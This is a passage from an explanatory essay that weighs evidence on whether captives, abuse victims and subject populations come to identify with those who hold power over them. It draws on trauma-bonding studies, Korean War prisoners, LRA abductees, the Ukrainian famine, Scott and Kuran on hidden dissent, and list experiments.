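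Other survivors described prisoners whose conduct looked much the same but had a different purpose. Eugen Kogon, who spent about six years in Buchenwald, wrote that political prisoners took over posts in the camp's administration and used them to protect people and support an underground. To keep such a post, a prisoner had to seem like a willing enforcer to the SS, and often to newcomers. In *The Survivor* (1976), the literary scholar Terrence Des Pres drew on many survivors' testimonies to argue that Bettelheim had misread this pretense and underestimated how much prisoners helped each other.

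Although some survivors dismissed the idea, Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, wrote in *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) that some prisoners who sought power over others had unconsciously tried to become like their oppressors. But he treated this as one motive among several, and he strongly objected to blurring the difference between victims and murderers.

Bettelheim's biographer Richard Pollak later doubted that Bettelheim had done research on the scale he claimed. Even if Bettelheim's observations were accurate, they show that some prisoners imitated guards, not that prisoners held for a long time usually identify with them. A prisoner might want a guard's coat because it was warm, or hit a newcomer because a guard would punish the whole group for the newcomer's mistake.

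### Stanley Elkins and American slavery

In 1959 the American historian Stanley Elkins used Bettelheim's claim in his book *Slavery*. White Southerners had long described a type of enslaved person, "Sambo", as docile, childish, lazy and devoted to his master. Elkins thought such a widespread stereotype must have some basis, but he rejected the racist explanation that Africans were naturally like this and argued that slavery had created the personality.

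Elkins reasoned that capture, the Atlantic crossing and sale had cut people off from their earlier lives. In his view, the master had almost total power on the plantation and was the only person whose opinion mattered. The slave therefore came to see himself as the master saw him, much as a small child depends on a parent's view. Elkins used the concentration camps to show that a closed system could quickly change adults' personalities, but he did not claim that a plantation was a concentration camp.

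Historians replied with evidence that enslaved people had not lived in a closed system. They planned and carried out revolts, including Gabriel's conspiracy in Virginia in 1800 and Nat Turner's rising there in 1831. Far more often, they ran away, worked slowly or broke tools, and slaveholders who described them as contented also paid for patrols to catch them at night.

Enslaved people had other relationships that mattered to them. In *The Black Family in Slavery and Freedom* (1976), Herbert Gutman used plantation birth registers to trace long marriages and children named after their fathers and other relatives. In *Slave Religion* (1978), Albert Raboteau described meetings, kept secret from owners, where people worshipped and prayed for freedom. In *The Slave Community* (1972), John Blassingame drew on autobiographies in which people who had escaped or gained their freedom described acting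 deferentially around white people and dropping the act among themselves.

Once their owners' power weakened during the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union army's lines. About 180,000 Black men served in that army. Some owners were astonished when the servants they had trusted most were among the first to leave.

Elkins was wrong to infer what enslaved people felt from the manner they adopted in front of those who could whip or sell them. Compliance, appeasement and identification would all look the same to a slaveholder, and slaveholders were the source of the stereotype. Bettelheim's theory could not make up for this weak evidence, because he too had inferred what long-term prisoners felt from what they did. The historians' reply shows that a master who saw devotion had very little reason to trust his impression, but not that no enslaved person ever identified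 with an owner. Eugene Genovese, who criticised Elkins, still found real loyalty and dependence in some households alongside resistance.

### How traumatic bonding is supposed to work

Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed traumatic bonding theory in 1981 to explain why some women remain attached to men who beat them. They attributed the attachment to a power imbalance and intermittent abuse in the relationship rather than to the woman's character, and thought these conditions could produce it in almost anyone.

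As Henderson explains the theory, the power imbalance reinforces itself. The dominated person comes to think less of herself and feels less able to manage without her partner. This makes her more dependent on him, while he forms an inflated idea of his own power. Each then needs the other to maintain the role they have learned.

The abuse also has to be intermittent. After a violent episode, the man apologises, promises to change and is affectionate for a time. Reyes, in *Traumatic Bonding*, distinguishes two rewards in this sequence. The woman first gets relief because the punishment has stopped (negative reinforcement), and then receives kindness from the same man who frightened her (positive reinforcement).

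In learning experiments, animals and people keep up a behaviour longer after rewards stop if the earlier rewards came only some of the time. One likely reason is that they take longer to notice that the rewards have ended. Suppose a man is kind to his partner on 95% of days, and each day is independent of the last. The probability of two cruel days in a row would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, so his partner would soon suspect that he had changed. If he is kind on only 25% of days, it would take about 21 cruel days in a row to be as unlikely.

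This could explain why a woman keeps hoping for better treatment, but not why she would love her abuser. Dutton and Painter therefore also drew on attachment theory, the psychiatrist John Bowlby's account of why people form strong bonds. Bowlby thought that danger makes people seek closeness to whoever they are attached to, and that the strength of the bond does not depend on how good the relationship is. A frightened child may cling to a violent parent because the child has no one else.

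Henderson reviews animal research that supports this. Infant monkeys kept clinging to artificial mothers that blasted them with air or pushed out brass spikes. In a 1955 experiment, dogs that a handler sometimes indulged and sometimes punished were more oriented towards humans than dogs that were only indulged. A later review found similar effects in birds, but concluded that young animals might fail to bond if the abuse was constant and they had another animal to attach to. The results are striking, but a puppy or an infant monkey depends on a caregiver in ways that an adult woman with a job does not.

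Traumatic bonding theory predicts that when a woman leaves an abusive partner, her fear subsides and her attachment becomes more noticeable because fear no longer competes with it. It also predicts that she will remember the good times more and the violence less, and will think him less likely to hurt her again. Dutton and Painter compared the bond to an elastic band that stretches as she moves away and then snaps her back.

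### The 1993 test

Dutton and Painter (1993) tested the theory in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*. They interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence, gave them questionnaires, and assessed them again six months later. They measured the women's attachment to their former partners, self-esteem and symptoms of trauma, and compared these with the amount of abuse, how intermittent it had been, and the difference in power between the partners. They also asked about the women's finances, personal histories and what they had invested in the relationship.

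Henderson describes two of the measures in detail. One was intermittency, for which each woman thought of the first, the worst and the last abusive incident and rated her partner's behaviour before, during and after it, from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). The score was the average change from the "during" rating to the "after" rating. A man rated −5 during a beating and +4 afterwards would score 9 for that incident, while one rated −5 and then −4 would score 1.

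For attachment, the women rated how well 20 statements matched their feelings. The statements included "Without him I have nothing to live for" and "I spend a lot of time still thinking about him".

After six months, the women's attachment had fallen by about 27 per cent. Total abuse, intermittency and power differences together accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in attachment at that point. Intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors.

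That is a large share for a psychological study, and the result fits the theory. But there are several reasons to be cautious:

- All the women had left abusive partners, and there was no comparison group of women who had left partners who had not abused them. Many people still miss a former partner after six months, so the remaining attachment may owe little to abuse.
- The women rated their partners from memory. A woman who still loved a man might remember his apologies as warmer than they were, which would raise his intermittency score. The theory itself predicts that attachment distorts memory in this direction.
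- A worse incident leaves room for a bigger change afterwards, so the intermittency score partly reflects how bad the incident was.
- A woman who often thinks about her former partner may be afraid of him. The scale also has items about love, but a high score does not always mean affection.
- With only 75 women and several possible predictors, the 55 per cent is probably somewhat higher than a repeat of the study would find.

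Henderson analysed data on 63 women from one of Dutton's projects. The same project also followed 75 women for six months and used the same measures, so her results are probably not an independent test. She classified the women by their general attachment style, and 55 had a style that involves a poor view of oneself. The women she called preoccupied, who look to others for a sense of worth, tended to remain more emotionally involved with their former partners. This suggests that a woman's usual way of relating to people may also affect how attached she remains. However, Henderson assessed these styles after the abuse, mainly by asking about the abusive relationship, so the abuse may have shaped them.

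She expected women with a preoccupied attachment style to report more intermittent abuse, but they did not. This result slightly strengthens Dutton and Painter's case by making it less likely that attachment style explains both the reports of intermittent abuse and the lasting attachment.

Only about 6 per cent of Henderson's sample had gone back to their partners within six months, whereas other studies had found return rates between 22 and 78 per cent. Many of the women still had feelings for the men, but these feelings had evidently not drawn most of them back. Reyes considers longing after separation the most puzzling part of the theory and writes that nobody has studied it rigorously enough to settle the matter.

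### Attachment without captivity

Dee Graham's theory of Stockholm syndrome in abusive relationships resembles traumatic bonding but gives more weight to isolation. She thought that a terrified woman who sees no escape turns to her abuser for comfort because he has cut her off from everyone else. The woman then becomes attached to his kinder side and comes to see the world as he does. In *Loving to Survive* (1994), Graham and her colleagues extended the theory to women's relationships with men in general, as a response to the threat of male violence. Her questionnaire study of students could not show that terror and isolation cause these feelings.

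A recent British study conflicts with her list of preconditions. For *The Invisible Abuser*, Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) interviewed 18 women who had stayed with abusive partners because they loved them. The women were financially independent, many lived apart from their partners, and none reported being held captive or facing threats when the relationship ended. In most cases the man had left, and the woman badly wanted him back.

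Many compared the attachment to an addiction. One said that separation was like coming off drugs and that "being without him was worse than the abuse". Three had moved to other cities to stop themselves from seeing the men. One of them had earlier been married for 12 years to a man who did not abuse her. She could not recall a really happy moment from that marriage but could list a hundred from the abusive relationship.

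Lesiak and Gelsthorpe conclude that intermittent reward and punishment can create a strong bond without captivity. They say Dutton and Painter made captivity a third condition, but *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* lists only two conditions, as does Henderson. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's interviews show that a woman can be strongly attached to an abuser who does not confine her, but not that intermittent treatment is enough to cause the attachment. They recruited only women who had become attached, so the study included no one who had been treated the same way and had not become attached.

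The researchers also argue that abusers create the bond deliberately. Some may well do so, but the researchers did not interview any of the men. All 18 women described difficult childhoods, which may have made them more vulnerable or may be more common among people who volunteer for such a study.

The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims* explains that many of these relationships began with intense affection, before any violence. If a woman was already in love when the abuse started, the abuse may have prolonged the attachment or made it more desperate, but it did not create it. A bank siege differs in that the captor is an armed stranger from the start.

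A controlling partner can also damage a woman's confidence without making her fond of him. Kassing and Collins (2025), in *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, collected written accounts from 15 Australian women whose partners had isolated, monitored and threatened them. One of them, called Alison in the study, lost her sense of worth and found it hard to make decisions. Her partner had said he would chop her up if she left. She had gone through much of what Dutton and Painter expected from a power imbalance, but she "just painted on my happy face" and tried to survive, because she was too frightened and embarrassed to tell anyone.

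### Choosing between the theories

The theories lead to different expectations about how a victim will behave and what happens after she gets away.

| Theory | What the victim does | What should make it stronger | After escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferenczi's identification | Guesses and satisfies the aggressor's wishes | Overwhelming fear and nobody else to turn to | Continues, with guilt and self-doubt |
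| Anna Freud's identification | Treats others as the aggressor treated her | Fear of attack or criticism | May continue towards other people |
| Traumatic bonding | Longs for the abuser and dwells on his good side | A larger power gap and sharper swings between cruelty and kindness | Continues, and may be more noticeable once fear fades |
| Appeasement | Acts in ways that calm the abuser | Greater danger and signs that friendliness works | Fades as the danger does |

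The best evidence for choosing between them comes from what happens after a separation. The women in the 1993 study kept most of their attachment for six months. An appeasement theorist could reply that some were still afraid, and Anderson and Saunders (2003), reviewing research on women who leave abusive partners, note that many realistically fear greater harm when they separate. But fear can't explain the British women who longed for men who had left them, and appeasement can't explain why a woman would move to another city because she is afraid of giving in to her own feelings.

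The evidence on intermittent treatment is less clear. Traumatic bonding theory predicts more attachment to a man who alternates between cruelty and kindness than to one who is always cruel, and the 1993 results fit this prediction. However, a woman also has more reason to keep placating an unpredictable partner, which could also explain the results. A 1987 study that Henderson cites supports the theory more strongly. Abused women in that study who had given up hope of the relationship changing were more likely to leave, as one would expect if occasional kindness keeps hope alive.

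Hostage cases fit traumatic bonding less well. The passengers whom the hijackers abused on the TWA flight wanted them to receive the maximum penalty. If a mixture of abuse and kindness created the bond, some of those passengers should have been the fondest of the hijackers. Ordinary liking for people who behave decently explains this better, although a hijacking of about a day may be too short for the repeated cycles that Dutton and Painter had in mind.

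Researchers have hardly any evidence with which to test either version of identification with the aggressor. They would need to record whether victims anticipate an abuser's wishes when he is absent, or become harsher towards people weaker than themselves, and compare the victims with similar people who had not suffered abuse. The most useful study of traumatic bonding would follow couples from before the first violence and assess attachment repeatedly. It could show whether alternating treatment increases attachment or whether women who are already deeply attached are more likely to stay through it.

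None of the evidence for traumatic bonding shows that victims are converted to their abuser's point of view. The women whom Lesiak and Gelsthorpe interviewed wanted their partners back but did not believe the men had been right to hurt them. They could explain exactly why the men were bad for them, and one compared herself to a heroin addict who knows that the drug will kill her.

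## Whether prisoners and subject populations come to believe in those who rule them

A single hostage case can show that a captive may come to like her captor, but not how often this happens. Wars and dictatorships put thousands of people under the same power at once, so researchers can sometimes count how many obeyed, how many say they believed in it, and how many behaved differently once it weakened.

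### American prisoners in Korea

North Korean and Chinese forces captured 7,190 American servicemen in the Korean War, and 2,730 of them died in captivity. The Chinese wanted propaganda from the prisoners and tried to win them over to Communism. According to Bryn Mawr College, prisoners signed petitions against the war, recorded appeals to their families to press for peace, and publicly confessed to dropping biological weapons. Many Americans concluded that the Communists could brainwash anyone they held.

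The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, thought the methods were less mysterious than that. In *Brainwashing* (1960), he explains that the Soviet police traditionally isolated a prisoner, while the Chinese put him in a small group of prisoners who were at least as far along in their "reform" as he was. In study groups throughout China, members wrote their life stories, criticised themselves and each other, and discussed a Communist text until everyone agreed with the official conclusion. Leaders rewarded confession and promised leniency to those who cooperated.

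The Chinese Communists had developed this approach during the civil war, when they were too weak to rely on force and needed recruits. Schein writes that they won many genuine converts among captured Nationalist soldiers. Those men could join an army that promised land to peasants like themselves, while American prisoners had much less reason to want to join.

The camp staff in Korea began with small requests. Global Dashboard describes how a prisoner might first admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, and then share it in a discussion group or on the radio. It quotes Schein's view that most men collaborated at some point by doing things that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could use. Kelman's experiment with schoolchildren suggests that small requests like these may change opinions more than heavy pressure does.

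Estimates of how many prisoners collaborated depend on what counts as collaboration. By one common estimate, nearly a third had acted as informers or propagandists, and by another, over 70 per cent had contributed something to the Chinese campaign. Julius Segal, who studied returned soldiers for the Army, classed about 15 per cent as collaborators, 5 per cent as resisters and the other 80 per cent as in between. The authorities found grounds to charge 192 men with serious offences.

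The sociologist Albert Biderman thought the public had badly misjudged these men. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, a review of his book *March to Calumny*, he argued that military officials had released grossly exaggerated estimates to prove that the Army needed more discipline. In his view, the prisoners had behaved as well as prisoners usually do. Biderman had also worked on the Air Force's studies of its own returned prisoners. About half of the 235 airmen whom the Chinese sent back after the armistice had experienced attempts to extract a false confession.

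All these figures measure compliance. A hungry man might inform on a friend for food, and an airman might confess to germ warfare so he could sleep. What prisoners did when they could leave is better evidence of belief.

Under the armistice, any prisoner who refused to go home spent up to 90 days in a neutral compound, where he could reconsider. Twenty-three Americans refused at first. Two changed their minds, and the Army court-martialled both. The other 21 went to China, along with one Briton. About 4,460 American prisoners had survived captivity, so roughly one in 210 went to China.

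Even these 21 were not all converts. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and had reason to fear a trial. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, wanted an education and a life away from American racism. Samuel Hawkins, the youngest, had enlisted at 16 and been unhappy with his father.

One of the 21 died in China within months, and three came home in 1955. Hawkins followed in 1957 and Adams in 1966, by which time most of the others had also left. James Veneris stayed until his death in Jinan in 2001. He is among the most likely cases of conversion. The men who left may have lost a sincere belief, or they may simply have been homesick and poor.

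Prisoners on the other side could also refuse to go home without having been converted by their captors. More than 14,000 Chinese prisoners, about two-thirds of those held by United Nations forces, refused to return to Communist China and went to Taiwan. Many had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists absorbed them into their own. Anti-Communist prisoners controlled some of the compounds and beat or forcibly tattooed men who wanted to go home.

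### Western civilians in Chinese prisons

The Chinese had much longer to pressure Western civilians whom they arrested as spies. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 of them after their release and described their treatment in *Chinese Communist "Thought Reform"* (1957). They had spent between one and five years in prison, and all 25 had confessed. A French doctor whom Lifton calls Charles Vincent took two days to describe espionage that he knew he had never done. An Italian priest, Father Luca, had resolved to say nothing false but held out for only two weeks. He recalled wondering why his interrogators would not tell him exactly what they wanted him to say.

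The method could produce a confession every time, but it changed beliefs lastingly only occasionally. Only a small minority of the 25 came out as apparent converts.

Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961), in *Coercive Persuasion*, studied American civilians from the same prisons, some of whom came closer to ideological conversion than the soldiers did. One likely reason is that a soldier in Korea usually had other Americans to grumble with, while a civilian might live for years with only Chinese cellmates, whose own release depended on reforming him. A civilian who took on their outlook but lost it after returning home had identified with them, in Kelman's sense, rather than internalized their beliefs.

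### Abducted fighters in northern Uganda

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group led by the spirit medium Joseph Kony, took much younger captives. It began fighting the Ugandan government in 1988 and abducted an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 people, mainly adolescents, from northern villages. In *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, Beber and Blattman (2013) tried to explain why an armed group would want children even though they fought less well than adults.

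Their survey started from lists of ordinary households, so it did not depend on former fighters coming forward. Heads of households named the young people who had lived there in 1996, and interviewers tracked a random sample of the survivors to wherever they were living. Between 2005 and 2007 they questioned 741 men and 619 women. Of all those questioned, 688 had been abducted.

The LRA's raiding parties seized almost anyone they found. A family's wealth and education did not predict whether the rebels would take its children. This makes the survey unusually valuable, because the abductees' loyalty can't be explained by supporters having volunteered.

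Thirty-one per cent of the abductees said they had at some time felt allegiance to the LRA or to Kony, and 11 per cent said they had wanted to stay. Among those held for more than two months, the figures were 63 and 26 per cent. One man, held for two years, said he had acted like a fighter to survive, but "for a point I forgot the survival and became a part of them."

Captives who never felt loyal were probably quicker to run away, which left a larger share of loyal ones among those held longest. Longer captivity may also have increased loyalty, since those who stayed heard more of Kony's message. The 63 per cent therefore does not mean that two months with the LRA would convert most people.

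Allegiance fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each additional year of age at abduction. It was 34 per cent among those taken at 11 to 13 and 22 per cent among those taken at 24 to 26. The youngest group also stayed for about a year on average, compared with four and a half months for the oldest. Greater exposure to propaganda does not explain these differences, because among captives held for more than two weeks, only 42 per cent of the youngest group reported receiving it, compared with 79 per cent of the oldest.

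Beber and Blattman explain this with a model of a rebel leader choosing between an adult and a child. The adult's ability is 1 and the child's is a smaller number, *y*. With effort *a*, an adult's raid succeeds with probability *a* and a child's with probability *ya*. The effort reduces the adult's payoff by *a*² and the child's by *y*<sup>ν</sup>*a*², where ν (nu) measures how much more easily the leader can indoctrinate a child.

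Suppose *y* is 0.8 and ν is 2. The same effort is then only 64 per cent as burdensome for the child as for the adult, because 0.8² is 0.64. Under identical rewards and punishments, the child will make 25 per cent more effort than the adult, which exactly makes up for the child's lower ability, since 0.8 × 1.25 is 1. With stronger indoctrination, the child would be the more useful recruit.

The leader can also keep recruits without winning their loyalty, by making escape look worse than staying. LRA commanders told abductees that if they fled, rebels would kill them or their families. When the government offered an amnesty, Kony banned radios, and his officers told those who had heard the news that the army would kill them. Twelve per cent of abductees said the rebels had forced them to kill a relative or close friend, which made many expect rejection at home. A child who believed the commanders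 was acting on information from his captors, as Enmark was in the vault.

The reported loyalty often did not last. About 82 per cent of all abductees eventually escaped and survived, and long-term captives described a moment when they stopped believing. One young man began to doubt Kony while still under his influence. He said that as he grew up, he saw that Kony's predictions were false and that the people abducted before him had all gone.

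The survey probably misses some loyal captives. It could not include the 29 per cent of male abductees who had died or never returned, and those who fought most willingly may have been among them. The survivors were also recalling old feelings after returning to communities that the LRA had terrorised, so some may have denied feeling loyal. But "allegiance" is a broad word. A boy who thought Kony could track him by the smell of holy oil might have meant awe or fear, and his answer does not show whether he thought the rebellion was right.

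### Ukraine after the famine

The LRA could threaten an abductee only until he got away. In Ukraine, Moscow's power to punish people rose and fell several times over eight decades, so researchers can compare how people in the same places behaved under strong and weak threats.

More than three million people died in the Ukrainian famine of 1932–34. The harvest had failed partly because of bad weather, but Stalin's government responded by confiscating food, raising the quotas of villages that had fallen short, and preventing starving people from leaving. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) asked whether the districts that suffered most became more obedient or more hostile.

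Districts with many deaths might have differed from the others before the famine, so Rozenas and Zhukov used unusual weather in 1931 and 1932 to predict how many people died in each of 386 districts. They then compared the districts' later politics using only the predicted differences in deaths. In a 2017 survey, people in the places with worse weather were more likely than others to call the famine a deliberate Soviet attempt to destroy Ukrainians.

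The table gives the estimated effect of doubling a district's famine death rate. Each number is in standard deviations, a measure of how much districts usually differ from one another, and a positive number means more opposition to Moscow.

| Years | Sign of opposition | Moscow's power to punish | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Few camps of pro-Soviet partisans | Mostly weak | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Votes against the only Soviet candidate | Strong | −0.45 |
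| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties | Weak | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protests under the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych | Weak | +0.50 |

The districts that had suffered most were the most obedient when Moscow could punish them and the most hostile when it could not. Their behavior could change quickly. In 1941, they supported the partisans less than other places did, but the gap shrank as the Red Army advanced, and by 1944 they supported the partisans more than other places did.

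Fear of the Germans may explain part of the wartime result. The occupiers threatened villages with another famine to stop them from helping partisans, and people who had already starved once would have taken the threat seriously. But Red Army soldiers born in districts hit harder by the famine were also more likely to desert, defect, surrender or go missing. Threats against villages behind the German lines would not easily explain that result, though it is only borderline statistically significant.

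The 2017 survey of three eastern provinces showed a similar pattern among individuals. People who had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. This difference disappeared in towns that separatists had held for 90 days, the longest period in the sample.

Rozenas and Zhukov's results are strong evidence that terror can produce a show of loyalty while leaving people more hostile underneath. They do not rule out that some people in these districts believed in Communism, because the estimates compare places with each other and do not count believers. The famine is also a poor test of traumatic bonding, because its victims received very little kindness.

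### James C. Scott on public deference and private dissent

The American political scientist James C. Scott begins *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) with an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." He argues that most subordinate people live this way. In front of the powerful they perform the respect expected of them, which Scott calls the public transcript. Among themselves, where no master or informer can hear, they complain, joke and plan, which he calls the hidden transcript.

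While living in a Malaysian village, Scott noticed that poor people spoke differently about rich landowners depending on who was present. He found similar accounts from slaves, serfs and members of low castes. An observer who sees only how such people behave in front of the powerful will mistake that behavior for their character, as Elkins did with enslaved Americans.

Rulers also have reasons to keep up public displays of loyalty. A ruler who makes people cheer may not care whether they mean it, because each person in the crowd sees thousands of others cheering and concludes that few would join in resisting.

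Scott distinguishes between people who believe their subordination is just and people who are merely resigned to it because they think nothing else is possible. He rejects the claim that such belief is common. He finds resignation more plausible, and psychologists have studied something like it in experiments on powerlessness, but he thinks scholars exaggerate this too. Serfs and slaves often imagined changing places with their masters, and they sometimes rebelled when they had almost no chance of winning, which they would not have done if they had been fully resigned.

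Scott allows that real belief may form in two unusual situations. One is when subordinates can expect to hold power themselves later, as young men can in a society ruled by old men. That prospect gives them a reason to think the arrangement fair. The other is when those in charge isolate subordinates from one another and watch them so closely that they cannot talk privately. He thought that very few places, such as thought-reform camps, came close to this.

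Schein's description of Chinese study groups shows how this second situation might change a person's mind. Members competed to uncover one another's real feelings, and as they grew closer they became better at seeing through excuses. A member who could neither hide his doubts nor leave might start looking for good points in an ideology he would have to accept anyway.

Even so, a great deal of dissent survived thought reform. In the spring of 1957, Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Communist Party. Within weeks, students and intellectuals, many of whom had been through years of self-criticism, were attacking officials' privileges and sometimes one-party rule. The party then punished hundreds of thousands as "rightists". Some of the critics had probably believed sincerely in Communism and wanted the party to live up to it, so their criticism does not prove that they had been pretending all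 along.

Scott tends to treat what people say to their equals as more sincere than what they say to their masters, but people perform for their equals too. A labourer who likes the landowner may keep quiet about it among neighbours who hate him. People can also complain and still accept the system. Russian peasants who defied local officials often claimed to be carrying out the tsar's true wishes. Scott rightly points out that this was a useful excuse if the rebellion failed, but a peasant who sincerely loved the tsar would have said the same thing.

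The Ugandan survey is also hard to reconcile with a general claim that captives only pretend. The LRA had lost its power over these former captives, and most had nothing to gain by admitting they had once felt loyal. Scott could reply that the LRA took children far from their families and watched them closely, which is close to his second exception. That is a fair answer, but it means his argument applies best to adults who still have families, friends and somewhere to talk.

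### Timur Kuran on preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating in public a preference different from the one held in private. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why governments that seem popular can fall within weeks. Rozenas and Zhukov draw on this idea when they argue that famine survivors hid their hostility to Moscow.

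Kuran illustrates the process with ten people, each of whom will protest only if enough others already are. Suppose the numbers they require are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person protests alone, since everybody else needs at least two. If the second person becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person joins the first, which is enough for the third, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

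These people's private opinions have barely changed, although public opposition has grown from one person to nine. Kuran thought something like this happened in Eastern Europe in 1989, when the collapse of the Communist governments surprised even many of their opponents.

Kuran warns that people falsify their preferences after a revolution as well as before it. Once the old government has gone, its sincere supporters have good reason to say that they always hated it. A sudden collapse therefore does not show that everybody had been pretending, and the crowds before and after it are not a reliable measure of how many people sincerely supported the government.

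Kuran also explains how pretence can lead to belief. If nobody dares to criticise the government, people stop hearing the arguments against it. Those who remember the arguments may still hold them privately, but their children grow up without hearing them and may come to accept the official view sincerely, even if they neither fear the ruler nor feel grateful to him. This process differs from traumatic bonding and could affect people who have never suffered violence.

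### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets survey researchers ask about a dangerous opinion without learning what any one person thinks. They randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees the names of four public figures, and the other sees the same four names plus the country's leader. Each person says only how many of the people listed he or she supports.

Suppose the first group's average answer is 2.0 and the second group's is 2.7. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should support about the same number of the original four figures on average. The extra 0.7 must come from the leader, so about 70 per cent of people support him. If 85 per cent say they support him when an interviewer asks them directly, about 15 per cent may be hiding their real opinion.

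The protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one name, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so true support could easily be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent. Asking 1,000 people directly would reduce the margin to about 2 points, but it would measure only what people are willing to say.

Several other problems can push the estimate up or down:

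- People tend to undercount when a list is longer. If the second group misses an average of 0.1 names, true support in the example is 80 per cent, and two-thirds of the apparent lying is a counting error. Researchers call this artificial deflation.
- Someone in the second group who dislikes all five people can answer truthfully only with "none", which reveals opposition to the leader. A frightened person may say "one" instead and so raise the estimate.
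- Careless people who pick a number at random will average 2 on the shorter list and 2.5 on the longer one. They pull the result towards 50 per cent, whatever the truth is.
- People who distrust the survey altogether may refuse to take part or may answer as if the interviewer could identify them.

For *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015. These put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. The researchers concluded that his approval ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

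When Frye and colleagues repeated the work between 2020 and 2022, the list experiments suggested that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls showed. They also tried placebo lists, which test the method on items that people have little reason to lie about. Those estimates were too low as well, a sign that the method itself was lowering the figures. The researchers could not be certain, but they thought Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated.

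In a 2024 article, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported a much larger gap in China, where over 90 per cent of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. Undercounting may account for some of this difference, as it seems to have in Russia. Even the lower figure means that about half of those surveyed supported a party they could not vote out.

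A list experiment cannot show why people support a ruler. The Russian survey of early 2015 took place about a year after the annexation of Crimea, which many Russians welcomed and which greatly raised Putin's ratings. A supporter who was proud of the annexation, one who had only ever watched state television and one who was grateful for a pension would each have added one to the count. To find out whether being under a ruler's power had itself produced any of this support, researchers would need to compare similar people who had been under that power to different degrees, as the studies in Uganda and Ukraine did.

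## Experiments on powerlessness and acceptance of what cannot be escaped

A list experiment can estimate how many people support a ruler, but it can't show whether living under his power caused that support. Psychologists have approached that question with experiments in which they make randomly chosen participants feel trapped, dependent or powerless, then ask all participants how fair they think things are. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the feeling probably caused the difference.

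Much of this research draws on system justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994. According to the theory, people tend to see the social order they live under as fair and legitimate, even when it disadvantages them. In *System Justification*, Jost, Liviatan and colleagues argue that people are motivated to see it this way because believing that a bad arrangement is fair makes it less painful to live with. Timur Kuran's account of children who never hear a government criticised doesn't require this motive, because those children lack information.

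Equally well-established research predicts the opposite. In a 1966 experiment by Jack Brehm and colleagues, people rated a record as more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. Brehm called this reactance, a drive to recover a freedom that someone has taken away. A captive might therefore come to accept captivity or hate it more.

### Depending on another person

In an experiment that Ellen Berscheid and colleagues published in 1976, students agreed to let the researchers arrange their dates for several weeks, then watched a recorded discussion that included someone they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person than to the others, remembered more about that person and liked them more. These results might seem to show that people come to like whoever controls what happens to them.

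However, a date is very different from a captor. Stevens (1993), in *The impression formation processes of asymmetrically dependent individuals*, classifies the dating study as one of symmetrical dependence, in which each person has equal control over what happens to the other. The students also had a pleasant reason to hope the other person was likeable.

Stevens and Fiske (2000), in *Motivated impressions of a powerholder*, studied one-sided dependence in two experiments and found that its effect varied with what people needed from the powerful person. In the first experiment, participants needed the other person in order to reach a short-term goal. They paid attention to facts that contradicted their first impression and did not explain them away, which makes sense if they wanted to predict what the person would do.

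In the second experiment in Stevens's thesis, participants expected the powerful person to evaluate their performance or abilities. They noticed unflattering facts about their evaluator but discounted them, and rated the evaluator more favourably as a result. The thesis also describes an earlier study in which people awaiting evaluation spent about 13 per cent longer on negative information than on positive information. On average they made 1.97 comments disputing or excusing the negative information, compared with 0.19 for the positive. Unlike the second experiment, that study had no comparison group of people who were not dependent on the evaluator. Stevens thinks people discount unflattering facts to protect their self-esteem, since it is reassuring to believe that one's judge is competent and fair.

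A hostage is more like the participants in the first experiment. She could die if she misjudges a gunman's mood, so she has a strong reason to see him accurately. The prisoners in Chinese study groups were more like the participants in the second, because other people constantly judged their progress. But nobody in either experiment was in danger, and thinking an evaluator is competent is different from caring about him.

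### When there is no way out

In *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010) tested whether people defend a country more when they think they can't leave it. In the first of three experiments, participants who read that their country was difficult to leave defended its system more strongly, even on matters unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women.

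The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes one experiment in which 28 Canadian women read a paragraph about emigration. Half read that leaving Canada would become harder, and half that it would become easier. All of them then read that men earned more than women. Those who expected trouble leaving were more likely to attribute the pay gap to innate differences between the sexes than to an unfair system.

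The result is striking because these women were defending an arrangement that disadvantaged them. But with only 14 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation, and small experiments that find a difference tend to overestimate it. The women had also only read a paragraph, and none had tried to leave Canada and failed.

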